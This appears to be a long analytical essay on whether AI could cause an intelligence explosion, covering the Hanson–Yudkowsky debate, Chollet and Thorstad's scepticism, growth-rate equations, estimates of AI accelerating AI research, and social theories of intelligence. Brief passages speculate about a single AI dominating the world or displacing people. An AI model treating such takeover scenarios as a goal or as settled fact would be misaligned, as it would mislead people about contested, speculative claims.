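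Calculators already do arithmetic as well as storing the answer, but AI agents can do many more kinds of reasoning. This matters for growth because a book can make a researcher more productive but can't replace one. If AI can replace researchers, their number no longer depends on how many people there are.

The same difference might instead slow the growth of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi were responding to a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people who solve problems for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them the answer, they may stop adding to that shared knowledge. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The discussions may have moved somewhere private, but then other people can't learn from them.

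In a simplified version of the model, the amount of shared knowledge next year is

(1 − δ)*G* + *H* + *M*

where *G* is the amount today, δ (delta) is the fraction lost each year, *H* is what people add and *M* is what AI adds. If a field loses a tenth of its knowledge each year and people add 5 units, it settles at 50 units. If AI leads people to add only 3, and adds nothing itself, the field shrinks towards 30. If AI adds 2 units, the loss disappears, and if it adds more, the field grows.

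Kallel and El Louadi reject the assumption in Acemoglu's model that AI adds nothing, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They also point out that people have raised similar alarms about new tools since Plato, and that societies adapted each time. That past adaptation is a reason to doubt that AI will make knowledge decline, but it has no bearing on whether AI will make it grow faster.

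### Who gained from each transition?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would benefit. A single AI could dominate the world only if others couldn't quickly copy its advances. Hanson argued that the winners' lead was much smaller in recent transitions than in the oldest ones. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, but farmers and industrialists had "far smaller leads".

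Hanson explained the difference between past transitions by how easily innovations leaked to others. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes behind the human brain, so that improvement spread only as humans did. But foragers could watch their neighbours farm, and a manufacturer could hire a rival's engineers. He expected AI innovations to leak too.

Researchers can use ancient DNA to check whether foragers learned to farm or farmers spread and took over the land. Early farmers should descend from local foragers in the first case, and mainly from people who lived elsewhere in the second.

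Evidence from the Near East, where farming began, supports Hanson, because no single people there kept farming to itself. In *Genomic insights into the origin of farming in the ancient Near East*, Lazaridis and colleagues (2016) found that the first farmers of the southern Levant and those of western Iran were genetically very different, and that each group descended largely from local foragers. In *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers of central Anatolia*, Feldman and colleagues (2019) found that the first farmers in what is now central Turkey also descended largely from local foragers.

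In Europe, by contrast, farming spread across much of the continent mainly because farmers' descendants migrated. *Massive migration from the steppe was a source for Indo-European languages in Europe* (Haak et al., 2015) found that early farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain were closely related to one another and quite distinct from local foragers.

A small share of forager ancestry does not prove that farmers killed the foragers or drove them out. Suppose 900 farmers settle in a valley where 100 foragers live. Even if every forager joins the farmers and has as many children as they do, only 10% of the valley's later ancestry will come from foragers. Haak and colleagues found that forager ancestry had increased in much of Europe by 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, so some foragers or their descendants did join farming communities.

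Hanson is right that farmers had a smaller lead over foragers than humans had over chimpanzees. But he makes farming sound more widely shared than it was in Europe, where the descendants of newcomers accounted for most of the population growth. Larger populations were also not necessarily better off. Yudkowsky describes early farmers as a hundred times as numerous as the hunter-gatherers before them but worse fed.

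Industry spread as knowledge much more than farming did in Europe, but as DeLong's income figures show, it still spread unevenly.

So far, improvements in AI have spread between developers, as Hanson predicted. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scored both men's predictions about fifteen years later, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulated brains, and that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was not a promising route to machine intelligence. But he expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Instead, most developers adopted the same basic design, the Transformer, so an improvement to it can help systems that handle language, speech or images.

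But leaks between AI developers may not help everyone else. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if AI systems traded improvements with one another, people could not install them in their own brains. People can benefit from what AI produces, but if its advantage lies in the design of its mind, their position is closer to that of chimpanzees, whose brains could not learn to talk, than to that of foragers, who could learn to farm.

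Hanson asked why AI systems in that position would fight people rather than trade with them. The foragers of Denmark had farming neighbours to the south for more than a thousand years and obtained stone axes from them. Then, about 5,900 years ago, farmers moved in. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft and colleagues, 2024) found that the change was abrupt and that the foragers contributed little ancestry to the later population.

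## Does civilisation's own self-improvement argue against an explosion?

Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI would be something new. Some sceptics answer that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years. People used writing to develop mathematics, mathematics to build computers, and computers to design better computers. Yet progress has stayed fairly steady, they say, because each step is harder than the last. If AI is the next tool in this series, it should keep progress going without setting off an explosion.

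### A loop that is already running

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A clever person who grew up alone in a jungle could do very little. In his view, civilisation as a whole does the inventing, and it has long been improving its own ability to solve problems. A better artificial brain would improve one part of that system, and some other part would then hold progress back.

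Chollet sees self-improving loops everywhere. Manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and investors reinvest their profits. He thinks rising costs and opposition always stop such loops before they explode.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (New Yorker, 2021). According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that mostly agrees with him, Chiang holds that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang's conclusion that an intelligence explosion looks "less plausible" the more we examine what it assumes.

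Numerals are a good example of civilisation improving itself. Multiplying XLVII by XXXVI is hard work, but a child can multiply 47 by 36. The child owes this ability to people who lived many centuries ago, and it does not help the child invent an even better way of writing numbers.

Chollet also says, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that science uses exponentially more people, money and computing power but produces only linear progress. He dismisses counts of papers and patents as measures of progress because they mainly reflect how many people work in science. He prefers a study by Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The total significance of each period's discoveries stayed roughly flat.

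Chollet compares science to a vehicle whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes, but which still won't reach infinite speed because air resistance rises too. In science, the resistance comes from having more to learn before one can contribute, more colleagues to keep up with and more expensive experiments. He calls this an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

The ratings are weak evidence for linear progress, because the result depends on the units. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially from the 1970s to the 2010s, but if we count each doubling as one advance, progress was linear, at one advance every two years. Experts who rate the significance of discoveries may well be counting this way.

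### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He agrees that the world is full of self-improving loops but argues that some are much faster than others. The chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is one of the fast ones, and it is dangerous even though investment accounts are also feedback loops. He calls the mistake of treating a process as safe because similar ones already exist "precedented, therefore harmless".

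His best example is the board game Go. Human players built up their knowledge over many generations and passed it on through teachers and records of past games. No single person could have rediscovered it all. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human player. So a single system can sometimes surpass the knowledge a civilisation has accumulated.

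But Go has fixed rules, so a program can play millions of games and know at once who won each one. Most research gives slower and less certain answers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI research is one of the easier cases. An AI agent can change a piece of software and quickly test whether it works better, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

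Yudkowsky also says that a glance at world output refutes the claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress. The claim fits poorly with the past ten thousand years, in which growth became far faster. Yet he broadly agrees with Chollet that science has progressed steadily in recent decades rather than accelerating, and he blames human bureaucracy for the lack of acceleration.

The two are closer than they sound. Output and research effort have both grown exponentially in modern times, which fits Chollet's view that steady progress takes more and more effort. The two mainly disagree about whether AI could supply that effort.

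Yudkowsky thinks AI could still improve much faster than civilisation has, because adding people is a poor way to add thinking. In a famous online match, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves together and were led by four chess masters. Each new person also has to learn from scratch, since knowledge can't be copied into a brain. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers, progress would be about 50 times as fast. He can therefore accept a severe bottleneck and still expect an enormous speed-up.

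### How quickly have ideas become harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful version of the sceptics' case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are warier and live in deeper water. A better fisherman will catch more of them, but the pond will still empty. AIs doing research would have better memories than people, which would help them master a large field, but the easy discoveries would still be gone.

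His main evidence comes from what Bloom and colleagues found about computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. By the end of that period, keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Other studies that Thorstad cites found a similar pattern:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s it produced less than one, after adjusting for inflation.
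- Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields were growing 15% more slowly.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is far more intelligent than any human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. Chalmers, for instance, assumes that a more intelligent designer can always build a proportionately more intelligent system. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than most people, yet he designed a computer while most people designed nothing important.

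Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good objections to Chalmers's argument, though they don't show that its conclusion is false.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. His evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, but those ratings use a logarithmic scale. A player with a 400-point lead has odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead raises them to about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

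He also expects physical limits and bottlenecks to slow AI down. The smallest transistors, for instance, are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits matter most for hardware, but a software-only explosion would still depend on how much the software could improve.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already allow for this. The question is whether the difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to find new ideas.

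### The condition for acceleration

A standard equation from growth theory, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applied to software, makes this question precise. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *R* the size of the research workforce. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time *A* doubles.

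Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates as *A* rises if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from three areas of AI research. The ratio is about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. For a ratio below 1, we can use the whole-economy figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on Bloom's data: a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. The ratio is then about 0.3, and each doubling takes just over three times as long as the one before. The table starts both cases with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent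 estimate for AI software.

| Doubling of *A* | Ratio of 1.4 | Ratio of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 14 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 3.7 years |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 12 years |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 36 years |

In the first case, the doublings take about 19 months in total, at which point the formula reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues expect real limits to intervene before then, but they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

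Their λ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models assume that extra researchers get in one another's way. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the ratio at about 1.4, growth still accelerates but takes nearly two years to become ten times as fast.

The condition also changes how we should interpret Bloom's evidence on chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or only about four doublings. When progress is steady, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the number of doublings in results for each doubling in effort, which was about 5 for chips.

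Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough. Chips are a prime example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns did not diminish nearly steeply enough to prevent one. If better chips had produced proportionally more chip designers, progress would have accelerated.

### Why human science did not explode

Better chips helped their designers but did not create more of them. Companies had to hire people to supply the extra effort, and each person took more than twenty years to grow up and learn the field.

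The older loop, in which technology fed more people, did produce more potential researchers, but only as fast as people could have and raise children. Chan and colleagues say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They estimate that if AI could do all AI research, software improvements at their current pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. Developers can copy a trained system, so they would not need to train each AI researcher separately.

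Chollet himself suggests in the AI Podcast interview that society adjusts the resources it gives to science to keep progress linear. When investment falls and progress slows, easier discoveries become available and somebody makes them. If this is right, past progress was steady partly because of how much people chose to spend, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold.

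Such a jump would matter even if λ/β were below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies employ only thousands.

Suppose that λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, so the ratio is 0.5, and that the workforce grows a thousandfold overnight. Progress becomes about 180 times as fast, then slows with each doubling of *A* and returns to its old pace after ten doublings. Those ten doublings raise *A* a thousandfold in six or seven months instead of nearly four years. This is not an explosion in Good's sense, because growth never accelerates after the initial jump, but the distinction might not matter to the people living through it.

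So Yudkowsky is right that the record of human science does not rule out an explosion. But for AI to do better, it must be able to replace researchers, and the ratio must be high enough for AI research in particular.

### Estimates for AI research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the ratio by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing in each field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate and lists earlier ones, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

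| Source | What improves | Central estimate of the ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The input data are also rough, because counting people who publish papers misses those who work in secret and those in neighbouring fields whose ideas turn out to be useful.

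Tadepalli doubts that a single ratio is enough. The simple equation implies that enough first-year students could replace a great researcher, which is hard to believe. He therefore separates efficiency gains, which let the same computers do more of the work AI can already do, from capability gains, which increase the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

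An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, because the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. The estimated return on efficiency is 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Growth accelerates only if that factor is more than 2.

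He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

Thorstad's complaint about local evidence applies to all these estimates, since they describe past research and the ratio could fall later. It must fall eventually, because software can't improve forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* guesses that after AI takes over the research, efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. Even the low figure would leave plenty of room for the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe, which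 requires software to improve only about 360-fold. But nobody has good evidence for where the limit is.

### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

*My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because progress also depends on experiments, data and larger training runs.

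In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published a larger estimate, based on internal data from Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to this question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

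A doubling in pace is strong evidence against the view that AI will be just another tool that keeps progress steady, but it does not show that λ/β is above 1. With a ratio of 0.5, progress could also speed up greatly while AI took over more of the work, then slow down once AI was doing all of it. To tell whether the ratio is above 1, we would need to know whether progress keeps accelerating when the number of people and computers stays fixed, but AI companies have been adding both.

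People also still do some of the most important work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Epoch doesn't build AI, so the test is only indirect evidence about work inside AI companies. But all research involves choosing good questions and recognising important results, and if AI can't do these things, progress will be limited by how fast people can do them.

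### Computing power and experiments

The equation for λ and β includes researchers but leaves out the computers they need for experiments. Suppose research effort depends on both, so that doubling computing power alone raises effort by 59% and doubling researchers alone raises it by 26%. This corresponds to exponents of two-thirds and one-third, roughly the split that Ho and Whitfill consider. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the computers, the ratio falls to a third of its original value. Even their estimate for language models, 1.89, would drop to about 0.6.

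That would rule out an explosion in software alone, but the result depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found that they largely can if small experiments are enough, but that extra researchers are of little use without extra computers if discoveries require tests at nearly the scale of the largest models. AI companies already use small models to predict how large ones will perform, but a method that works at a small scale sometimes fails at a larger one.

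Much of AI's recent progress also came from more computing power. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and more computing power for the rest. The split is uncertain, and his simulations vary the algorithms' share from 31% to 71%. An explosion in software alone would lack the growth that came from more computing power. Developers also needed computers for the experiments that led to better algorithms, so software may have contributed less by itself than the estimate suggests.

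Time could be a limit too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a developer can't fully test it until training finishes. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much this can improve a model.

*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the more AI agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they will duplicate one another's work, so AI will become central to research without causing an explosion. This corresponds to a low λ in the equation. The worry is reasonable for copies of the same system, which may all start with the same idea.

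The number of researchers and the amount of computing power increased together, so their effects on past progress are hard to separate, and better records won't settle how much computing power matters. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, including one that would randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power. If teams with little computing power made nearly as much progress as the others, a shortage of computers would be unlikely to stop an explosion.

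## Was each earlier explosion a new social unit of thought, and will the next one be?

Forecasts of an AI explosion usually count researchers and computers but leave out how the researchers work together. Evans and colleagues think this organisation matters most. They argue in a March 2026 essay in *Science* that every past intelligence explosion joined existing minds into a larger unit that could do what no member could do alone. They expect AI to form another such unit, with people among its members.

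Most people in AI use "intelligence explosion" differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defined it much as Good did. That definition doesn't require a single mind. If a million copies of an AI worked together to design a better AI, the explosion would be both social and self-improving. Showing that intelligence is social therefore wouldn't rule out the kind of explosion Good described.

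### From primate groups to bureaucracies

Evans and colleagues start with primates, which they say became more intelligent as their groups grew, not because their habitats were difficult. Language then created the cultural ratchet, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this shared intelligence out of people's heads and into institutions, which can carry out plans that outlast everyone working on them. In their account, none of these explosions upgraded the "cognitive hardware" of individuals.

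AI continues the series because large language models learn from what people have said and written to one another. Evans and colleagues see two kinds of society forming around these models. One is inside the models, which seem to reason through internal debate. The other is made up of "centaurs", mixed teams in which one person may direct many AI agents or one AI may serve many people. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and a copy that gets stuck can start its own team. Intelligence would then grow as a city does, and policies designed to stop a single giant mind would target something that may never exist.

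They also deny that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of than a person. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the related point that any definition of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. This gives us good reason to distrust a single scale, but Good's argument doesn't need one, because his machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity.

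### Where the idea comes from

Agüera y Arcas developed the idea in a 2025 book, *What Is Intelligence*, whose closing part is called "Evolutionary Transition". Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk about the book, also titled *What Is Intelligence*, summarises the mechanism. Living things that depend on one another have to predict what the others will do. When they merge, the combined creature is better at predicting others and harder to predict. Its neighbours then have a reason to become better predictors too, so the process could reinforce itself.

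In the book's account of human history, unlike the essay's, living together led to better individual brains. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas dates the human intelligence explosion to when people formed societies, and argues that human brains began to grow then.

Both versions rely on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in the 1990s. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a transition happens. Living things that interact form clusters, and the clusters compete. Natural selection favours clusters whose members cooperate, divide the work and control conflict. New ways of passing on information help the members coordinate, until the cluster behaves as an individual. This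 is how single cells became animals and how some insects came to live in colonies.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list ends with the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Writing, law and bureaucracy are later additions that fit the theory less well. In many transitions, units that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. A Sumerian scribe, unlike a liver cell, could leave the larger whole and still reproduce. Writing does meet the theory's other test, which is a new way of passing on information, so one can count it as a transition without showing that a state became a new individual.

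### Did larger groups make primates more intelligent?

For the first step in the series, Evans and colleagues cite *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998) by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so Dunbar reasons that a large brain must bring a large benefit. He thinks the benefit is social, because an animal in a bigger group has more relationships to keep track of.

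He tested this on the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, which makes up 50% to 80% of a primate's brain. He compared its size with group size and with measures of how hard each species has to work for food, such as the share of fruit in its diet and the area it ranges over. The neocortex was larger in species that live in larger groups, but its size did not vary with any of the food measures.

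DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system made no difference. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that this is because fruit is harder to find and often harder to open than leaves, and because it provides more energy to run a large brain.

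In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) replies that all but five of more than fifty published analyses support a link between brain size and group size. He says the critics used the wrong statistical method. Standard regression identifies whatever best predicts brain size, and that may be diet because a large brain needs rich food. Diet would then make a large brain possible without being the reason for it. Dunbar prefers path analysis, which compares different chains of cause and effect. He reports that all four published path analyses found that larger groups favoured larger brains, which then led to changes in diet.

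The distinction between a cause and a condition is a good one, but we can learn little from the number of studies on each side. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 earlier studies, only three of which covered more than 50 species. Two of those three found effects of diet and other ecological factors but not of social life. The third found an effect of group size but did not test diet.

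Grabowski and colleagues also object that the usual correction for shared ancestry assumes that a species adapts to a new way of life at once. When they modelled brains as adapting gradually, they found relatively larger brains in species with more complex social lives and relatively smaller ones in species that ate mostly leaves. These effects are modest compared with that of body size, which accounts for about 80% of the differences in brain size between primates. Leaf-eating, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the remainder, or about 6% of the total.

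Part of the dispute arises because studies measure brain size differently. Shultz and Dunbar's *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life was associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. On this evidence, group size probably mattered, but Evans and colleagues are wrong to dismiss the difficulty of finding food.

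Whichever side of this dispute is right, the social brain hypothesis also fits poorly with the series that Evans and colleagues cite it to support. The hypothesis says that animals in larger groups evolved larger brains, but the series involved no such upgrade to individual brains.

### Human brains grew too

The human brain roughly tripled in size over about four million years. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) tries to work out why with a mathematical model. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction. Her brain learns skills, which she uses to get more energy. She may work alone or with a partner to get it from nature, compete for it against another individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair.

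González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of these challenges and looked for the one that produced bodies and brains like ours. The best mixture was 60% facing nature alone, 30% cooperation against nature and 10% competition between pairs. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the real 1.3 kg or so.

In the model, cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's skills and spend less energy on her own. The challenge of getting food from nature alone made brains grow. The 30% figure therefore doesn't mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth.

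However, the model produced human-sized brains only if young people kept benefiting from learning more skills. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since a child with many skilled people to learn from doesn't soon run out of useful things to learn. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) likewise found that a model of seven human and prehuman species needed both a challenging environment and, apparently, cumulative culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) also models culture as a cause of brain growth.

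So social life may still have been essential, though more as a source of skills than as a contest between rivals. None of this is settled. *Why did the human brain size evolve* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that human brain growth happened only once and nobody can repeat it as an experiment. If a model reproduces the right brain size, the causes it includes could have been enough, but other causes might produce the same size.

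The historical claim is much stronger for writing, law and bureaucracy. Dunbar predicts from the pattern in apes that human brains suit groups of about 150 people, and he counts 23 studies of communities and personal networks that found roughly this number. Early states had many thousands of people, whose brains had the same design as those of earlier hunter-gatherers. Records and official posts let strangers work together without keeping track of one another personally.

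| Step | What joined minds together | Did individual minds improve too? |
|---|---|---|
| Primate groups | Lasting relationships | Yes, the neocortex was larger in species with larger groups |
| Human societies and language | Cooperation and speech | Yes, brains grew, though the date of language is unknown |
| Writing, law and bureaucracy | Records and official posts | People learned new skills, but with the same kind of brain |
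| AI agents | Messages, shared files and copying | Yes, developers keep training more capable models |

In the two oldest steps, individual minds improved as groups grew larger. Only writing and the steps after it fit the essay's description, because by then people could make quick progress only through better organisation and better tools. Nobody in Sumer could redesign a brain, and evolution was far too slow. AI developers can improve both the individual system and the organisation, so we can't infer from the growth of states without better brains which will matter more for AI.

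### A conversation inside one model

Evans and colleagues support the step to AI mainly with experiments that two of them helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models of similar origin and size. Another AI model then checked the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering a question, changing viewpoint or disagreeing.

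The reasoning models showed far more of these signs, even after allowing for the length of their output. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to include a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions.

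It is uncertain whether those voices are really there. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It attributed words to the right speaker 82% of the time in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four. So it can separate speakers when several exist, but the test doesn't show how often it would find several speakers in the notes of one person thinking carefully.

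The researchers also tested whether conversation improves reasoning. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and made it stronger or weaker. The model then played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern doubled the model's accuracy over 1,024 puzzles.

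In a further experiment, researchers trained two small models on the same problems and correct answers, written as either a dialogue or a monologue. The models then practised Countdown, with rewards for right answers and correct formatting.

| Test on Countdown | More conversational | Less conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise pattern strengthened, compared with no change | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B after 40 steps of practice | 38% | 28% |
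| Llama-3.2-3B after 70 steps | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after 150 steps | 40% | 18% |

A Qwen model that had seen neither kind of example also became more conversational as it trained, although nobody rewarded it for that. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and eventually matched that of the version that had started with dialogues.

These results are good evidence that questioning and disagreement help a model to reason, but weaker evidence that the conversation itself causes the improvement. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results almost six more times per puzzle. Kim and colleagues estimate that more checking and similar habits explain about a fifth of the improvement, but they don't know how the pattern produced the rest. Strengthening a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening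 a random pattern unrelated to conversation.

The experiments don't establish Evans and colleagues' claim that conversation causes leading models to do better on hard problems. The experiments that varied how conversational a model was used much smaller models, mostly on an arithmetic game. For the large models, Kim and colleagues report only a statistical association between conversation and performance.

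It also isn't clear that dialogue inside one model amounts to a society. Members of a human group have different knowledge and goals and can leave, whereas the voices in a model's reasoning come from one set of parameters and have access to the same text. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the model simulates a group or one mind thinking through a conversation. They note that some psychologists regard all human thought as an internalised conversation.

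If that is enough to make thinking social, a single giant mind could be social too. It might hold millions of internal debates in one company's data centres without any person taking part. These experiments therefore can't show that the next explosion will be spread across many minds, let alone that it will include people.

### Would many agents learn more than one?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues offer a better reason to expect AI to be social, because theirs depends on how AI learns rather than on an analogy with the past. A model that learns only from existing human writing can't easily go beyond it. If it learns from its own output, it tends to lose rare cases, and its output becomes less varied. Other agents can give it something new to learn from, because whenever one finds a better strategy, the others have a new problem to solve.

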